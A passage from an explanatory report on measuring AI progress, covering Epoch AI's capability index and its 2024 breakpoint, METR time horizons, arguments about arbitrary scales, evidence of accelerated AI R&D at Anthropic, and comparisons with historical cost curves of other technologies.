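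The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 afterwards. Adding the breakpoint improved the Akaike criterion from 48.8 to 43.6 and the Bayesian criterion from 50.4 to 47.0, which implies about 42% less squared error. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, the fit with a breakpoint had the better Akaike score in 90% of them and the better Bayesian score in about 80%. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

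Searching for the best corner often finds one in data that have none. When Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on simulated data with a constant pace, it found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the twofold threshold they had set for detection. A real acceleration may also be gradual, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, and the test of the 2024 corner did not include a smoothly accelerating curve.

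Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the first one came out in September 2024, five months after the corner. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection about METR's series, where the faster trend starts in February or March 2024. A jump in scores when reasoning models arrived could explain the mismatch, because a fit whose two lines have to meet can't show a jump and would put the corner months too early. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines to data from September 2026, reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models 6, and the reasoning line started several points higher. The two lines meet in early February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards.

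That is only part of the answer, because progress among non-reasoning models sped up as well. Their highest score was 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. Over the next twelve months it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other developers needed a year to catch up, which would make 2023 look slow and 2024 look fast. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

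Since September 2024 the record score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks, while the trend line had risen by about three points. A pause of that length is not unusual, since o1's record lasted almost fifteen weeks.

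### The same progress in points and in minutes

GPT-4 has 126.2 points in the September 2026 edition of the index and a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's revised series. GPT-5 has 150.0 points and a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon doubled 5.9 times while the index rose by 23.8 points, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.0 points. (GPT-4 had 125.8 points in an earlier edition, which gives 4.1 points per doubling.) The table uses this rate to predict the horizons of four other models.

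| Model | Index | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 52 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 129 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 213 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 8.4 hours | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

All four predictions fall within METR's intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is an easy test to pass. The three Claude models have longer horizons than the index predicts. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so this would be expected if Anthropic's models are better at programming than at other things.

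Ho and colleagues fitted a line to predict the logarithm of METR's horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual tests that had enough data. By their equation, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the public index.

At 4 points per doubling, a steady gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 3.4 months. This progress is a straight line when plotted in index points but an exponential when plotted in minutes, with the horizon growing almost twelvefold each year. For Claude Fable 5, the conversion gives a horizon of about 31 hours, which is beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

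### Lewis's argument that no axis is privileged

Gregory Lewis argues that neither chart measures general capability, because nobody knows whether equal steps on either one are equal improvements. The index's units are equal by assumption, because its formula uses a logistic function. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped functions can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Without an assumption about the function's shape, the scores show only which model is ahead.

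Minutes are a real unit, but Lewis thinks they lead to odd conclusions about capability. Opus 4.5's horizon is 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is 399 minutes longer. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress before it. He suggests that the horizon's exponential growth comes instead from how long tasks take people. If each step in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, a model that improves by equal steps will have a horizon that grows exponentially.

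He concedes that a different S-shaped function would change the index's overall shape very little. His deeper objection is that even a perfect scale for answering test questions would not be a scale for the skill the tests are supposed to measure. This is harder to refute, but it applies less to narrower claims. The claim that METR's time horizon doubles every few months is about a length of time in minutes, so it can be true or false whatever capability is.

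### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Lewis's argument does not make every claim about a trend arbitrary. Let y be a model's position on one scale and z = g(y) its position on another, where g is smooth and always rises with y. The chain rule of calculus gives

z′ = g′(y)·y′

If y stops growing, so does z. If y suddenly starts growing twice as fast, z does too, because y, and therefore g′(y), has the same value just before and just after the change. Over a longer period, g′(y) changes as y does, so steady growth on one scale can be accelerating or slowing growth on the other.

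| Claim about a trend | Survives moving the zero and changing the unit | Survives any smooth, rising change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| One model is ahead of another | Yes | Yes |
| Progress has stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Progress suddenly doubled its pace on some date | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is levelling off at a ceiling | Yes | Yes, unless the ceiling moves to infinity |
| Progress is twice as fast as two years ago | Yes | No |
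| Progress is linear | Yes | No |
| Growth passed its inflection point on some date | Yes | No |
| Growth is exponential | No | No |

On the index, the ceiling of a test score moves to infinity, because 100% corresponds to infinite ability. The ceiling that Ge and colleagues found in METR's data stays finite. Their limit of about 208 minutes converts to about 150 points, and Claude Fable 5 is 12 points above that, so their forecast of a plateau failed in both minutes and index points. The inflection point of June 2025 exists only in minutes, since the index follows the logarithm of the horizon.

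The April 2024 change in slope should remain under a change of scale if the scale is smooth, but Lewis doubts that it is. Test makers design tests to separate the current best models. From 2024 they produced many hard tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. Lewis calculates that these newer tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If they weighted the scale towards the strengths of reasoning models, steady progress would appear to speed up as models reached them. METR's collection has a similar division between its single-step tasks and its longer ones, and the best models moved from one to the other at about the same time. If both measures have this flaw, both would show an acceleration that never happened.

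There is little evidence on this. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML. That fits Lewis's account, since WeirdML is a single test and has no seam between tests. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change.

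### Human time and money as scales

The usual reply to Lewis is to choose a scale whose units mean something outside the tests. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's horizon as an example and trace the idea to the Lexile Framework for reading. Epoch gives up such units so that its index can combine many unrelated tests. Human time has a true zero and a fixed unit, so a claim of exponential growth in it has a definite meaning. But the number of minutes in a task depends on whom the researchers time, and it is a poor guide to work that nobody has timed.

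Measuring progress in money avoids that problem, because customers show how much a better model is worth to them by what they pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. He thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it, because free and cheap open models compete with the paid ones.

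Total growth can speed up on this scale even when no company's growth rate rises. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has grown about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. If two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd sees the main question as whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it dominates the total.

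Revenue also rises when a company finds new customers for an existing model, so it measures adoption as well as capability. That makes it a poor scale for deciding whether the models themselves improved faster in 2026, though it is a good one for economic importance.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

The strongest evidence that it did is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of improvement by that month. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and saw the test scores of models never released to the public.

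The main public evidence in the assessment is the slope of Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only random error. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

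Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model put the speed-up at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, and METR knew them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The newsletter thezvi argues that these internal models make it hard to maintain that Anthropic's Mythos brought a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same, a reading the public models alone could support. But the internal models are only a few points at the end of a short series, where individual points affect a fitted slope most.

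Epoch AI's index shows no such change in the record across all companies, which kept rising at 14 to 15 points a year until June 2026. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic was partly catching up. Its best public models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when Anthropic was 3 points behind the record. From there to Claude Fable 5, which took the record, they gained 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Ending the comparison with Claude Opus 5 in July instead lowers the second rate to 18 points a year and the ratio to 1.4. The public data support METR's finding that Anthropic sped up, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a factor of 1.4 from a factor of 2.

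Epoch AI's data also end on 1 September, so they could not have shown a general acceleration in the autumn. The index's "on trend" result covers released models up to the summer, while METR's estimate covers one company's models up to October, including some that no outsider can test. If the unreleased models are as strong as METR reports, the public record should move above the 14-point line when they or their successors come out.

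The comparison also depends on the scale. "Twice as fast as before" compares models at different levels of capability, and such a ratio can change with the scale, as the table of claims shows. If the newest tests are steeper than the old ones, as Lewis argues they were in 2024, the 1.9 figure is too high. METR therefore also relied on other evidence, including data on training compute. It is confident that training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

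In response to the assessment, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027, thezvi reports. The newsletter agrees with the direction of such changes but asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar speed-up for months. Because those companies have an interest in the answer, an outside estimate is still useful, even one with a wide range.

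METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details would help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

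## How AI trends compare with the recorded improvement of other technologies

Most AI data series cover less than a decade, which is too short to show how long such growth lasts. Records for other technologies span several decades, and some of those technologies have since stopped improving. These records show how often steady improvement continues and how large an error to expect when extrapolating it. But most of them track costs, while most AI series track what the best system can do regardless of price.

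### The Performance Curve Database

Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute built the Performance Curve Database from journal articles, government reports and market research. It lists the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of each technology by year, and often how much the industry produced. The unit may be a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. For DNA sequencing, it is one sequenced human-sized genome, according to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*.

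*How predictable is technological progress?* uses whatever data J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond could find. The series for chemicals end abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Some units also changed over the years. The database counts a television set as one unit however much sets improved, so its cost series understates progress. Electricity has a stable unit, but making coal and nuclear power cleaner and safer raised their prices. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units would make forecasts more accurate.

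### Six laws of falling cost

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used 62 of the series to compare six proposed laws. Each series had at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, and the longest had 39. One of the laws is a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time. Gordon Moore's original law was about the number of transistors on a chip. Another is Theodore Wright's, proposed in 1936 from data on aircraft, in which cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made.

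| Law | What cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time, t | y = B·e^(−mt) |
| Wright | Cumulative production, x | y = B·x^(−w) |
| Wright with a delay | Cumulative production a year earlier | as above |
| Goddard | Annual production, q | y = B·q^(−s) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | y = B·x^(−w)·q^(−s) |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | y = B·e^(−mt)·x^(−w) |

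The researchers tested the laws by hindcasting. For each possible past year, they used only the data up to that year to forecast the cost in every later year on record, then compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

Nordhaus's law matched past data well but produced large, erratic errors on later years, so the researchers dropped it as overfitted. The other five laws performed similarly. Wright's law was the best, and Moore's was close behind, though somewhat worse at long horizons. Goddard's was worse at short horizons. Forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the law. The most accurate forecasts were for beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium, whose costs changed slowly.

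None of the six laws sets a minimum cost. The study therefore shows that a steady decline is a useful forecast over many years, but not that it forecasts better than an S-curve would.

### Why Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to tell apart

If cumulative production grows exponentially, Moore's law turns into Wright's. Suppose that

x = A·e^(gt)

Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

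y = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate m while its production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = m/g. Solar modules, for example, have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Nagy and colleagues estimate that module production doubled roughly every three years. The record fits both a fall of 10% a year and a fall of 26% with each doubling of production, whether time or experience caused the decline.

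The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series, and that the measured w was close to m/g. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws' forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts in the vast majority of cases.

The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If the growth rate halves, costs should fall half as fast under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to determine which law forecasts better. AI researchers face the same difficulty, because computing power, spending and capability have all risen exponentially together. Extending METR's trend by calendar date assumes something like Moore's law. The model by Whitfill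 and colleagues, in which slower compute growth delays progress, is closer to Wright's law.

### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond changed how Moore's law treats surprises. In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a constant plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks n have a standard deviation K. In a random walk, the gain from a surprisingly good year is permanent and the next forecast starts from the latest reading, whereas in a straight-line fit the gain is a temporary departure from the line. For METR's series, a random-walk forecast would therefore start from Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours, while the long-run line would put the next model back at a few hours.

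The forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes. Their average is the last reading minus the first, divided by m, so everything in between cancels out. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year ahead and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front accounts for the error in estimating K from few readings.

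A record from 2020 to 2026 has six yearly changes, so the fraction is 5/3, and the expected squared errors are 1.9 one year ahead, 7.5 three years ahead and 20 six years ahead. The table compares their square roots, which are typical errors in units of K, with those from longer records.

| Length of record | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 yearly changes | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
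| 15 yearly changes | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 33 yearly changes | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

For transistors, K was 0.24 and the drift was −0.50 a year. With that much noise, forecasts from a six-year record are typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 1.9 after three and 2.9 after six. The forecast for six years ahead is a 20-fold fall in cost, so cost is fairly likely to fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

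Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the 53 of their 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tend to cluster. That raises the six-year error in the transistor example from a factor of 2.9 to about 4.5.

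Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts for 53 technologies showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. If most of the technologies had been close to a cost floor, costs would have fallen more slowly than forecast. Something like that did appear at longer horizons, though with much less data. Longer records also gave better forecasts, as one would expect if the pace of improvement rarely changes permanently. This is the best statistical evidence for extending exponentials, but Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies by looking at their complete records, so they left out some whose progress gradually stopped.

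Forecasts can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the database, improved more slowly after 2013. Its cost fell by 0.84 a year in logarithms from 2001 to 2013, or 57% a year. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a genome then fell from roughly $5,000 in 2013 to roughly $500 in 2022, or about 0.26 a year in logarithms. Had the earlier trend continued, the 2022 cost would have been below $3. But the series was very noisy, with K at 0.83, and the formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 40 over nine years. The actual error was a factor of nearly 200, which is large but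 only about one and a half times the typical error on the logarithmic scale.

### Rates of improvement and the S-curve tradition

Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues collected performance measures as well as costs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises their findings: across 73 measures in 28 fields, such as electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, performance rose exponentially at widely varying rates. The rates range from 3.1% to 65% a year and stay roughly constant over time, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018). Performance doubles in about 22 years at the slowest rate and in a little over one year at the fastest.

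The same research group found that patents can indicate how fast a field improves. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that patent citation counts and publication dates explained 76% of the variation in improvement rates across the 28 fields. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) used patents to estimate rates for nearly every technology that can be defined. These estimates are predictions from a statistical relationship, so they add no new evidence that technologies improve exponentially.

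Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, drew a different conclusion from similar material in a 1986 book, arguing that a technology's performance follows an S-curve. Engineers at first struggle with basic problems, then improve the technology quickly, and finally run into its limits. He advised companies to spot the slowdown early and move to the next technology. Clayton Christensen examined this advice in 1992 using disk drives. He found that the S-curve described the whole industry reasonably well but was a poor guide for a single firm, because manufacturers that used the same recording technology reached its apparent limit at very different densities. The apparent limit depended on how hard a firm tried, which made it difficult to infer from a curve.

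Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis did the 2005 research on 14 technologies that found steps instead of a single S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), their follow-up with two statisticians, compared forecasts for 25 technologies in lighting, displays, data storage, printing, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the performance of the best product on sale, using a measure such as light per watt or pixels per square inch. They withheld the last five years of each record and fitted their curves to the logarithms of the rest. The table gives the median error over the withheld years.

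| Forecast | From past performance alone | With added data, such as the number of rival technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
| Steps separated by waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Using past performance alone, the logistic curve forecast better than the exponential, but it lost this lead with the added data. Forecasting no improvement for five years was more accurate than using either curve. The step model did best because performance often stayed flat and then jumped. The average time between improvements was about 20 years for incandescent lamps and 15 months for magnetic storage.

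This result does not necessarily contradict the success of exponential forecasts for cost, because the two studies measure different things. Manufacturers can reduce the cost of a product slightly every year, whereas the best product on sale improves only when someone launches a better one. Sood and colleagues also tested only one five-year window for each technology, mostly 2005 to 2009, while Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts. One of the models that Sood and colleagues compared was their own.

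Waiting for an S-curve to flatten can hurt a company even when the theory is broadly right. Liquid-crystal computer monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, and by 2006 it needed a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal displays.

### Airspeed and computer chips

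Alexander uses the official airspeed record as an example of successive technologies extending one trend. The record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, when a propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached that speed. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the fastest piston-engined aircraft since then have reached only about 850 km/h. Jets took the record in 1945 and raised it to 3,530 km/h by 1976, when the American SR-71 set the current record.

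From 1906 to 1976, the airspeed record doubled about every 11 years on average. Extending that rate to 2026 would have given a forecast of about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. The record stopped at 3,530 km/h because few customers had a use for anything faster and building it was very expensive. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at twice that speed in 1967. The airspeed record tracked the best performance at any price rather than cost, as do METR's time horizon and the record on Epoch's index.

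Transistor counts on computer chips kept growing exponentially after growth in clock speed slowed sharply. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and ran at 0.74 megahertz (MHz). Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, a doubling every two years for 53 years. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, doubled every 2.7 years until it reached 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in 2004, when chips began to overheat. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 GHz, but they would have exceeded 600 GHz if the earlier trend had continued.

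Designers responded by putting several processors on each chip, so total computing power kept growing. Clock speed had plateaued by 2005, so anyone using it to measure progress would have wrongly concluded that computing power had too. Even the growth in transistor counts depended on a series of new materials and manufacturing methods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that when Moore's law was fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast's range.

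As in the theorem by Ge and colleagues, the airspeed and clock speed trends each lasted only as long as new advances kept arriving. But the earlier data in either record did not show that the trend would end. Airspeed stopped rising for lack of demand and clock speed because of heat, and a forecaster had to know about those limits to predict the end of either trend.

### The price of a fixed capability

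The AI data series closest to those in the Performance Curve Database is the price of a fixed level of performance. Developers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so the price of reaching a given test score depends on the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they estimated how fast the price fell at a constant score. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but its interval of 0.7 to 32 does not rule out rising prices.

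The price of achieving the best GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest group. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may have special ways of making strong models cheaper. The price of any capability may also start high, fall quickly and then approach a floor, in which case the fast declines for today's best scores will not last.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of only its cheapest models, matching 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. The logarithm of its matched-model index, which tracks each model's own price from month to month, fell by only 0.07 a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. The logarithm of its hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and holds quality constant, fell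 by 0.51 a year, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.89.

The table compares these estimates with the cost declines that Farmer and Lafond calculated. All figures are average yearly changes in the natural logarithm. The OECD and Epoch AI figures are as Zhu reports them, with the OECD's total fall of 80% over 22 months converted to a yearly rate.

| Series | Yearly change in the logarithm | Change per year |
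|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity, US | +0.13 | +14% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | −10% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | −36% |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% |
| AI, per token at constant quality (Zhu) | −0.51 | −40% |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | −44% |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% |
| AI, prices across several kinds of model (OECD) | −0.88 | −58% |
| AI, fixed science score (Gundlach and colleagues) | −1.67 | −81% |
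| AI, fixed mathematics score (Gundlach and colleagues) | −2.46 | −91% |
| AI, cost of a completed task since 2023 (Epoch AI) | −2.56 | −92% |

AI prices have fallen at least as fast as transistor prices did, and on some measures several times faster. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Zhu's index is the more natural comparison because most of the database covers technologies industry by industry. But its per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI used to estimate the price decline for completed tasks, so the index cannot be used to confirm or refute that estimate.

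Prices also include profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated out part of that effect by looking at open-weight models, which any company can run, so they sell near cost. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics test. After dividing by a 1.4-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware, they attribute roughly 3-fold a year to better algorithms. On the mathematics test, that leaves a further 2.5-fold yearly price decline for competition between sellers, which can continue only until margins are gone.

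Zhu's index fell in steps. Half the total change came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. This pattern resembles the steps and waits that Sood and colleagues found in other technologies. The seven months without a fall are weak evidence of a floor, because the interval for that period, from −0.19 to +0.28, is also consistent with a continued decline at about two thirds of the earlier rate.

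### AI series without a counterpart

A fixed level of capability became cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on a test rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times more. Holding cost constant cut the rate of improvement roughly in half on the science test and by less on the other two.

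The time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and record benchmark scores mix better technology with greater spending. The database has no such series, since it tracks the changing cost of a fixed unit. The closest historical parallels are records such as airspeed, which stop improving when funding ends. Training compute has no counterpart in the database either. It is an input, closer to the database's production figures than to its costs, and its growth of four to five times a year reflects developers' spending as well as chip performance. The price of computing does have a counterpart in the series for transistors and memory.

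METR's doubling time for AI is four to seven months, while Magee's fastest field takes over a year to double. This does not establish that AI is improving two or three times as fast as any earlier technology, because Lewis's objection to treating minutes as a scale of capability applies here too, and the AI figure allows costs to rise.

Even the price comparison depends on a capability scale with arbitrary units. Zhu suspected that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models on the scale had leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated yearly price decline shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the three statistical treatments, which is about as large as the main estimate. Counting transistors avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding how far apart they are on a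 scale.

AI price records are also very short. The earliest estimates start in 2023, which gives three yearly changes, and the error formula divides by zero when m = 3. Monthly data provide more changes, but these are not independent when a single launch moves the whole index. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had noisier records, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. If that relationship held for a price that falls fivefold a year, K would be about 1.2, and a one-year forecast from a six-year record would typically miss by a factor of more than five. No technology in the database improves that quickly, so this is a guess about how large the errors could be.

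Comparisons with transistors and DNA sequencing also start from the most successful cases. Only five of the 66 technologies, DNA sequencing and four types of electronic hardware, became cheaper by more than 0.12 a year in logarithms. Chemicals, which make up more than half of the list, mostly improved by 2% to 10% a year, and the cost of nuclear power rose. The database requires a long record, so it excludes technologies that failed within a few years. AI drew forecasters' attention because it was already improving fast, so it will probably improve more slowly in the future than it has recently, even if no ceiling is near.
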